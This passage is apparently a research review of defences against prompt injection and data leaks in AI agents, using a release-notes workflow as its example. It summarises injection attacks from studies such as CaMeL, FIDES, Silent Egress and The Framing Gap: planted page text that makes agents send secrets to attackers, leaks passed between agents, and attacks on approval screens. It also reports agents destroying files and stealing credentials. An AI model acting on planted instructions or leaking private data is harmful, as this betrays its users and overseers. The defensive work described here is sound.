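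For the release-notes company, the larger problem is that the experiment separates the reader from the actor, not private data from public output. If the reader opens a ticket and puts the hospital's name in the summary field, the actor receives it. In the experiment, the user never asked for anything to be sent, so the actor could resist an attack by doing nothing, but an actor that publishes release notes has to post every time.

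### The dual-model pattern, one task at a time

The OpenClaw actor reads whatever the reader wrote, but in the dual LLM pattern, the model that chooses the actions does not see even a summary of the untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses three requests to an office assistant to explain how this works.

The first request is to send the user's top three emails to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. An ordinary agent reads the emails before it calls the messaging tool, so an instruction planted in them could change where it sends them. Under the pattern, the emails stay in a variable, and the privileged model passes that variable to the messaging tool by name.

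For the second request, the assistant has to summarise the emails before sending them. The privileged model uses the quarantined model to summarise the variable's contents. The software stores the summary in a second variable, which the privileged model sends, again without reading it.

The third request is harder because the right action depends on the emails' content: the assistant should create a calendar event only if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can return only yes or no to the privileged model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool. A stranger's email can therefore influence whether the assistant creates an event, but its text never reaches the privileged model.

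In all three cases, a planted instruction can still make the quarantined model give a false answer, which the assistant will then use. Writing release notes resembles the second request because the steps are the same for each release and only the text changes. The pattern would suit the company's workflow, but someone else would still have to check the text.

### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

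Debenedetti and colleagues built the pattern into a system called CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They also added a defence against the manipulation of data within a correct plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to the system, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
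2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policies to the tags.

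The part of CaMeL most relevant to publishing is its control over who can receive private data. For example, a policy might block an email that draws on private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data. If tickets carry a staff-only tag, the interpreter will refuse to post even a legitimate release note based on them, so the company would still need a person to authorise the release.

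CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs. *CaMeLoT*, according to its full title, adds temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events, to check a plan before it runs. Temporal logic seems a natural way to express a rule such as "approval must come before publication".

Because a CaMeL agent commits to a program in advance, it can run a follow-up search only if the privileged model planned for one. An ordinary agent can decide to search again after reading the first result. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results before it sees any, so developers must add that information to the tool descriptions.

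Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Better models seem to write better plans, but even the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, had a substantial average loss of 13.4 points.

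### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to data. It lets the planning model read a tool's result if reading it would not make the label on the model's context more restrictive. Otherwise, it puts the restricted parts in variables. In an email, for example, the model might see a trusted timestamp but only a variable name for the message body.

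If the planner needs more information, it can query a quarantined model or open the variable. Opening the variable lowers the trust level of the planner's context, and the policies may then block later actions. FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can carry, from yes or no, to a menu choice, to free text. A company could then let a yes-or-no answer based on an outsider's text influence an action, but refuse free text from the same source.

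Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows the agent to take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it. The second allows the agent to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. They tested variants and combinations of these policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments.

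An ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES without its policies allowed 21, because its planner could still open an untrusted variable and carry on. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, or against an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies, so the extra machinery in FIDES mainly helps the agent get more work done under them.

The effect on finished work was large. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the lead of FIDES over the restricted ordinary agent grew from 8 points to 16. The results varied widely by environment:

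| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the travel tasks, the policies rarely blocked the agent's work, and FIDES did worse because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. Many of the banking tasks failed by design because the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a planted instruction works. No policy based only on where text came from can allow the user's request and still block the attack.

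The zero depends on what Costa and colleagues counted as an attack. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspecting them by hand. Across all the designs, they excluded calls that the policies had blocked, actions that the policies permitted, and attacks that changed the wording of an answer without redirecting the agent or breaking confidentiality. The last exclusion matters for publishing because it would cover a false security warning in the release notes.

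The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which also gave the labels an advantage they would not have in practice. A company does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to restrict more of them or risk missing one. The rules do not depend on the wording of an attack, but the test used only a fixed attack that had worked well against GPT-4o.

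FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It controls the direct movement of data, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule that prevented it would block almost any public action after a private read.

### When one protected agent instructs another

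A staged workflow often has two agents, and securing each one separately does not secure the pair. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents using GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one searched a database and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

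The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data, and their plans did not change. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. As a result, the messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and Denning's two processes lost a label in the same way.

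They also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, some user request will let untrusted data shape another set of instructions. The proof assumes that each agent can return a tool's output and use one tool's result in a later call.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions but cannot see the data, stored in named variables. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and it preserves the tags on data as it moves between agents.

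In the multi-CaMeL experiments, researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent had crossed a boundary between agents. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

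Two older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and other researchers have used adaptive attacks to break every frontier model they tested.

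Multi-CaMeL's tracking is known to be incomplete, because the interpreter can miss some of the implicit flows that Denning described. The experiments also used no rules about who may receive private data. Planted text did not take over the agents' plans, but in this configuration a permitted message could still contain a private detail.

At the release-notes company, boundary laundering could happen if a publishing agent received the draft as part of its instructions. Putting the draft in a data variable or having an ordinary program post it would prevent that.

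### Rules that leave everything within reach

Telling a model which text to distrust takes much less work than rebuilding the workflow. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared such warnings with limits on the network. An agent running on a small open model previewed and summarised a web page while holding a secret in its context. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker. Across 480 runs with different versions of the attack, the agent made an outbound request to the attacker's server in 88.1%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so someone who approved only the final answer would have missed nearly all of them.

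To compare defences, the researchers ran one version of the attack 30 times under each condition. With no defence, the attack always succeeded. A rule in the system prompt telling the model to treat web content as data lowered the success rate to 66.7%. Tags around the untrusted text made no difference on their own, but tags and the rule together lowered the success rate to 56.7%.

An allow-list, which let the agent contact only a few named domains, stopped every leak, though the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. A second network rule, which blocked suspicious domains and words in web addresses, also stopped every attempt, but an attacker can choose a less suspicious address. No leaks occurred with filters that looked for passwords or random-looking strings either, but those results are hard to interpret because the model attempted the leak in only 23.3% of runs with one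 filter and in none with the other. A filter that acts after the model has chosen its request should not change how often the model tries.

Lan and colleagues note that an attacker might get around an allow-list by using a compromised site on the list. For release notes, the list has to include the company's own website, and GitLost showed that data can leak through an approved destination.

#### A separate channel for the page

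Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested a stronger form of marking. Their agent held a secret token, which it was forbidden to send anywhere but one trusted host, and had to summarise a web page controlled by an attacker. GPT-4o ignored ten kinds of openly worded attack, but when the page presented the same leak as a routine part of the task, 40% of attempts succeeded. Removing the rule made little difference, so Rahman and Kim conclude that the model was mistaking planted text for part of its task rather than being persuaded to drop a refusal.

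Rahman and Kim compared defences on Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta. In the "channel separation" condition, the model received its rules, task and tool descriptions in one input channel and the web page in another. This told the model where each piece of text came from, but the same model still read the page, held the token and chose the outbound request. The reworded attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% when everything arrived in one channel, so the attack remained practical in both conditions. Rahman and Kim do not conclude that separate channels raised the success rate, because they ran each condition only once, and identical tests of GPT-4o had given 31.9% in one run and 40% in another.

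Training the model to respect the channels did not stop the leaks either. SecAlign, a published version of the same model with such training, still leaked in 32.5% of cases. It resisted a standard injection in all 20 control runs, which suggests that it was set up correctly and that its training did not extend to this kind of attack.

Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The planner chose the tool call without seeing the page, and the reader summarised the page without access to the token. Rahman and Kim point out that this result follows almost directly from the design, because a reader cannot reveal a token it does not have. The agent produced an acceptable summary in nine of ten harmless runs.

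This is the closest of these experiments to separating private data from public text, but it tested an easy case because the summary didn't need the token. Withholding the token from the reader therefore made the summary no worse. But release notes need information from the tickets, so the company can withhold its passwords and customer list from the drafting agent, but not everything private.

Rahman and Kim also attacked one of their own defences, a guard that blocked any request carrying the token to an untrusted host. After they extended it to recognise several disguised forms of the token, it stopped all of those. It blocked no attempts that used three forms it had not been built to recognise, and a third of those attempts succeeded, the same share as with no guard. An allow-list avoids this weakness because it checks where data is going and does not need to recognise the data.

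#### Marking text and removing it

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared marking and removal directly on two very small open models. In its three kinds of attack, planted text is meant to change the task, reveal another customer's secret or trigger a forbidden tool. The benchmark tested each defence on 48 attack cases in total.

With no defence, 37.5% of attacks succeeded. With markers around the untrusted text, 43.8% did, a difference of only three cases. None succeeded when the forbidden material was removed before it reached the model. A score for ordinary work, based on whether answers contained expected words, fell from 0.361 to 0.335 with either defence.

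Removal helped only where the researchers applied it. Filtering out other customers' records stopped all leaks of their secrets but did not stop the attack that used the forbidden tool. Restricting the tools stopped that attack but left the leak rate at 18.8%, the same as with no defence. Removal was also unusually easy in this experiment because the researchers had created the secrets and knew exactly what to delete.

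Alpay and Alpay express the difference as a formula. Let q be the probability that the forbidden material remains visible to the model. The chance of a violation is then

risk = q × p(open) + (1 − q) × p(closed)

where p(open) is the chance of a violation when the material is visible and p(closed) is the chance when it is not. Markers leave q at 1, so protection depends entirely on the model's behaviour. Removal lowers q. If a later check misses at most a share r of the violations that reach it, the final risk is at most r times this result. With markers alone, a reviewer who missed a quarter of the violations would let through about 11% of the attacks in this benchmark.

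### The designs compared

The studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so the percentages can be compared only within a study. "Not measured" means the study did not report completed tasks for that design.

| Design | What it separates | Attack success | Tasks completed | Did attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output, one agent (Cheng and Tsao) | Nothing; the agent summarises in a fixed form | 14.18% | Not measured | No |
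| Reader and actor (Cheng and Tsao) | Reading untrusted email from sending | 0.31%; 0% with structured output | Not measured | No |
| FIDES with policies (Costa and colleagues) | Restricted data from the planner's decisions | 0 successes, against 152 for an ordinary agent | 50%, against 84% for an ordinary agent without policies | No |
| CaMeL in each agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Untrusted data from each agent's plan | 0.2%, against 12.9% without it | 21.6 points fewer, on a separate benchmark | No |
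| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | The same, and data from instructions between agents | 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer, on a separate benchmark | No |
| Prompt rule and tags (Lan and colleagues) | Nothing; the prompt marks untrusted text | 56.7% | Not measured | No |
| Domain allow-list (Lan and colleagues) | The agent from unlisted sites | 0% | Not measured | No |
| Separate input channel (Rahman and Kim) | The page from the instructions, within one model | 38.8% | Not measured | Reworded attacks, but not tailored to this design |
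| Planner and reader (Rahman and Kim) | The page from the secret and the tool | 0% | 9 of 10 | Reworded attacks, but not tailored to this design |
| Markers around text (Alpay and Alpay) | Nothing; the prompt marks untrusted text | 43.8%, against 37.5% with no defence | Word-match score of 0.335, against 0.361 | No |
| Removal before reading (Alpay and Alpay) | Forbidden material from the model | 0% | Word-match score of 0.335, against 0.361 | No |

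## Experiments on reviewers: do people catch what the gate shows them?

Most of the designs so far depend on how well a person checks the finished text. Alpay and Alpay's formula includes a term r for the share of violations that the final check misses. Experiments on people who approve agents' work suggest that r is often large. In the largest experiment, it was 86%. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on release notes. In the closest study, people saw messages and posts in which an agent had disclosed something private, and about half of those people were happy with the agent's version.

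### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", an automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code for most of its paid individual and team plans, replacing per-action approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compared this reviewer with people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

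The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

A person would therefore have added very little as a second check behind auto mode. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so together they would have blocked 943 commands, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers and auto mode made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were probably hard for both. A company that puts a person behind an automated reviewer can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates.

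Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

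With this many testers, chance is a minor concern. The setting matters more, because the testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Anthropic was also defending a product change that took effect a week after it published the result. It does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A low catch rate is still plausible, since Claude Code's users also approve nearly every prompt in real work. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

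The result applies best to per-action approval. If the release-notes company asked an employee to approve every ticket search and then the post, the prompt that mattered would come after many harmless ones. An employee who sees only the finished notes, once a week, has an easier job, though she has to find a problem in a page of text rather than in one command.

### Errors that pass the automatic checks

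In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people found mistakes in an agent's finished work. Each participant had six short programming tasks. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, test it, question the agent and make corrections before submitting it. The code had to pass automatic checks before submission, but participants were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

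In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent" defect, which the checks did not detect. A hospital's name in the release notes is a silent defect in this sense, because the draft passes the password scan and reads well.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%). The company therefore shouldn't let a reviewer's confidence decide which drafts get a second look.

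Nearly everyone did some checking. In only 6 of the 71 cases did the participant rely on the automatic checks alone. The trouble was usually with what they checked:

- In 23 cases, they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5 cases, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5 cases, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.
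- In 4 cases, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. For release notes, a targeted check would be to open the ticket and see whether the customer had agreed to be named, whereas reading the draft for tone and accuracy is a general check.

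Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defects they had found, so we can't conclude that forcing reviewers to wait ten minutes would help.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Over the whole experiment, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

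Feedback is more promising. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of that. More of their checks addressed the right risk in the second half, though they didn't check more often.

### Private details in text about to go out

Reviewers can judge code by whether it works, but a private detail in an agent's draft may be accurate, relevant and well written. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) studied whether people notice such details. Each of 300 US adults received one of six scenarios with invented messages, notes and calendar entries. Participants wrote their own reply or post, read the agent's version, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or liked both.

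Every agent draft disclosed something it shouldn't have. One was a therapist's Facebook post that described a patient's recovery, and another was a book editor's post that included inside information about an upcoming release. The survey did not mention privacy until participants had made their choice.

Of the participants, 48% preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. The researchers then listed the private details and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one. In their own drafts, participants had disclosed an average of 15.7% of the details they rated as harmful. Their choices would have raised this share to 55.0%, or to 38.4% if a leak counts only when the participant strictly preferred the agent's draft. Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Many others prevented the leak by luck because they rejected the draft for its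 style.

The drafts came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers selected ones that leaked. The study therefore can't show how often today's agents disclose too much, but its evidence about readers is less likely to be out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that writing a draft first may have made participants more alert than an ordinary user. On the other hand, participants were choosing between texts in a survey and weren't responsible for a real patient or employer.

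Participants also disagreed with the researchers about what was private. In the book-editor scenario, people's own posts disclosed 23% of the details the researchers marked as sensitive, but only 2% of those the participants considered harmful. Someone who doesn't think a detail is confidential won't remove it, however carefully she reads. The release-notes company needs a written rule about naming customers, because otherwise each reviewer will apply her own.

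#### When finding private details is the whole job

Research on redaction shows that people do better when someone tells them to look for private details and says which kinds count. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, removed names, dates, locations and similar details from nurses' notes. By their figures, one person finds 81% of such details and two people who reach a consensus find 94%, which reduces the misses from 19% to 6%.

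Neamatullah and colleagues' software found about 94% of the identifying details in a new set of medical notes and missed no patient's name, helped by a list of the hospital's patients. Checking release notes against a customer list works the same way. But the researchers thought even this accuracy was probably insufficient for publishing medical records, and the details their software looked for were much more clearly defined than "anything a customer told us in confidence".

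Later work on redaction also gives little reason to trust unaided reading. In the user study for *RedactionBench* (2026), 16 people viewed each document, and the best models matched or exceeded their combined judgments. In *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (2025), the Northern Ireland Ambulance Service reports occasional errors despite thorough training. None of these redaction studies tested people reviewing an agent's draft.

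### What a better screen changes

Reviewers can judge only what the approval screen shows them or lets them look up. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, a user wants to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with the invoice rows and the user's original restriction.

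| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the file was built from | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

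Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the final statement is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests on each of the last two screens.

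Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests in a test where half the requests were harmful. Real reviewers see harmful requests far less often and may be less watchful. The statement also has to be correct, and in separate tests the program that traces where a file came from detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses one, a reviewer who has learned to trust it may look less closely. Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study in which some of the statements are deliberately wrong.

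#### Plain words, and who has the last one

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested prompts written for people outside the software industry. The study had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

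In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and 27 of 34 people refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. Both rates are far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the plain wording may not be the reason, since Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in all and more than a third of them were problems.

For a second group, a model screened the actions first. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer can therefore flag every problem without preventing it, if a person then approves the action. For release notes, it would be safer if the program refused a draft that names a restricted customer until someone records the customer's consent.

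A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the system asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, including the public post in 15 of 31 cases. The prompts had the same wording as the first group's, so wording alone does not determine what people approve. But the comparison is imperfect, because only people who had chosen "ask" saw these prompts, and Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone.

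#### Reassuring explanations

Showing reviewers more information can also mislead them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one, participants judging the agent's answers identified 39% of the wrong ones when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

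The final study tested a new screen built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. If a review page includes the agent's reasoning, as AWS recommends, these results suggest placing it below the evidence or behind a link, so that reviewers don't read a plausible explanation first.

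### A screen for the release notes

The experiments support some parts of a review screen better than others. The table lists four that matter for publishing.

| What to show | What the reviewer would see | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and audience | "Public release-notes page: anyone can read this" | Partly. Showing the exact recipient helped, but only in combination with other details |
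| Exact text | The finished page, with links and images | Not separately. People who read full drafts still accepted private details |
| Passages from private sources | Highlighted sentences, each beside its ticket | Only for whole files, with an uncertain benefit |
| Changes since the last version | Added and deleted words | No. Some participants asked for something similar |

The gate should show the audience prominently because a person can read a text carefully and still overlook who will receive it, as happens when someone presses "reply all" by mistake. Automated reviewers seem to benefit from this information too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, including data theft. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Several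 things changed at once, so the audience information may account for only part of the improvement.

Showing reviewers the exact text means showing them what an action will do, not just the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it displayed a command without its consequences. A prompt that reads "publish notes.md" has the same fault. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the approval screen so that the reviewer sees something different from what the workflow will do.

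Marking private passages is harder for release notes than for the invoice file. A statement that the draft "was built from private tickets" would be true every week, so reviewers would soon ignore it. The screen has to highlight particular sentences, such as those that name a customer or repeat wording from a restricted ticket. But an unmarked sentence may still be private, and reviewers could be more likely to miss it if they skim everything that isn't highlighted, though nobody has tested this.

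In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three participants wanted a clearer view of how the agent had changed its plan. A reviewer who could see the changes in a corrected draft would not have to reread all of it. The comparison should be with the last version she saw, because a comparison with the last saved version would leave out any changes saved since then.

The company could also ask the reviewer for a reason before releasing anything highlighted. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a process in which reviewers of government documents write down why a passage is too sensitive to release. For release notes, the reviewer would do the reverse and briefly explain why it is acceptable to name this customer. This would direct attention to the right question, although its effect on errors is unknown.

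None of the experiments matches the company's case, so it should test its own reviewers. It can occasionally put an invented customer's name in a draft, set the publishing program to block that name, and count how often the reviewer removes it. If reviewers catch all of 20 planted names, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, so a small test can't prove that they rarely miss names. But if they miss 10 of the 20, the company will know that its approval gate isn't working.

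## Usage data: how approval works in deployed products

Companies that sell coding agents can see how people answer approval prompts in their own projects, where a wrong answer may have consequences. In March 2026, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, and doesn't explain how it chose the sessions it counted.

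### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate depends on what the agent asks for as well as on how carefully people read. Let b be the share of prompts that a careful person would refuse, r the share of those that the reviewer approves anyway, and f the share of harmless prompts that she refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b × r

Suppose 1% of prompts are bad, and the reviewer refuses 2% of the harmless ones because she wants the agent to do something else. If she catches every bad prompt, she approves 97.0% of all prompts. If she catches none, she approves 98.0%. A small change in the agent's behaviour could hide that one-point difference.

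A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless, since an automated reviewer that never gets bored can also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, it approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. To measure carelessness, researchers need requests they already know to be bad, such as the planted commands that Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved.

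The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Rejections more than halved in five months, perhaps because the agent made fewer foolish requests, or perhaps because people had stopped reading the prompts. Changes in users' settings probably lowered the approval rate, because when people write rules that let routine commands run without asking, the remaining prompts should be less routine and harder to approve.

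### Why people push back on plans

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, but vigilance doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the usual answers to a plan: approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The third answer presumably counts as a rejection, although the user may only want part of the plan changed. Many people who see a plan also asked for one, so they expect to read it.

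A user who asks for changes to a plan has usually read it, but a click on "yes" doesn't show that the user read anything. The agent presents a plan once, in ordinary language, and stops while the user can still shape the result. When it asks permission to run a shell command, it interrupts work already under way, and the request may be the fortieth the user has seen.

Finished release notes share most of the plan's advantages, which is a reason to ask for one approval of the final text rather than many approvals of ticket searches. This is an argument by analogy, since Anthropic gives no rejection rate for finished texts. A reviewer may also focus on style, as many people did in the survey of agents' messages and posts.

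### Permission given in advance

Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Such a rule might cover only one test command, but a rule that covers every Python script allows almost anything, because a script can do anything with the user's files. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule for all shell commands and another 43% had a rule for all scripts of a particular type. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, but even if they are shares of rule writers, about 24% of active users had in effect given blanket permission.

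OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, where Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python".

People also seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share rose to over 40% by a user's 750th session, and that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something looks unusual.

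That is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which the user can usually undo, but it doesn't suit public pages, which are much harder to take back.

### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* takes its title from "YOLO mode", a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. It covers 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026, across 13 products. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

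The researchers traced each report to the model, the surrounding software, the user's review, or a combination of these. User review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance, and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some reports in both groups. An uninformative prompt might ask to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

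In most of these 105 cases, nobody saw an approval prompt, so a clearer approval screen would directly help only in the smaller group, where someone saw a prompt and misjudged it. The researchers think the two problems are connected, since people who keep getting prompts they can't judge eventually switch them off.

The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. This doesn't show that switching prompts off is harmless, because the reports cover many products over two years and, like the published leaks, can't be used to calculate a rate. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, after the researchers had defined the categories by hand on 100 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output.

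Planted instructions contributed to 21 reports, while 130 involved a model making a mistake. This suggests that mistakes are more common, but stolen data is easier to overlook than a deleted folder. In 8% of the cases with evidence of what the user knew, the user never found out, and most of those cases involved stolen credentials.

#### One review at the end

The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent works as if the changes were real, and the user accepts or discards them at the end. YoloFS interrupts the user only when the agent requests access that the user hasn't yet allowed or denied, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a read.

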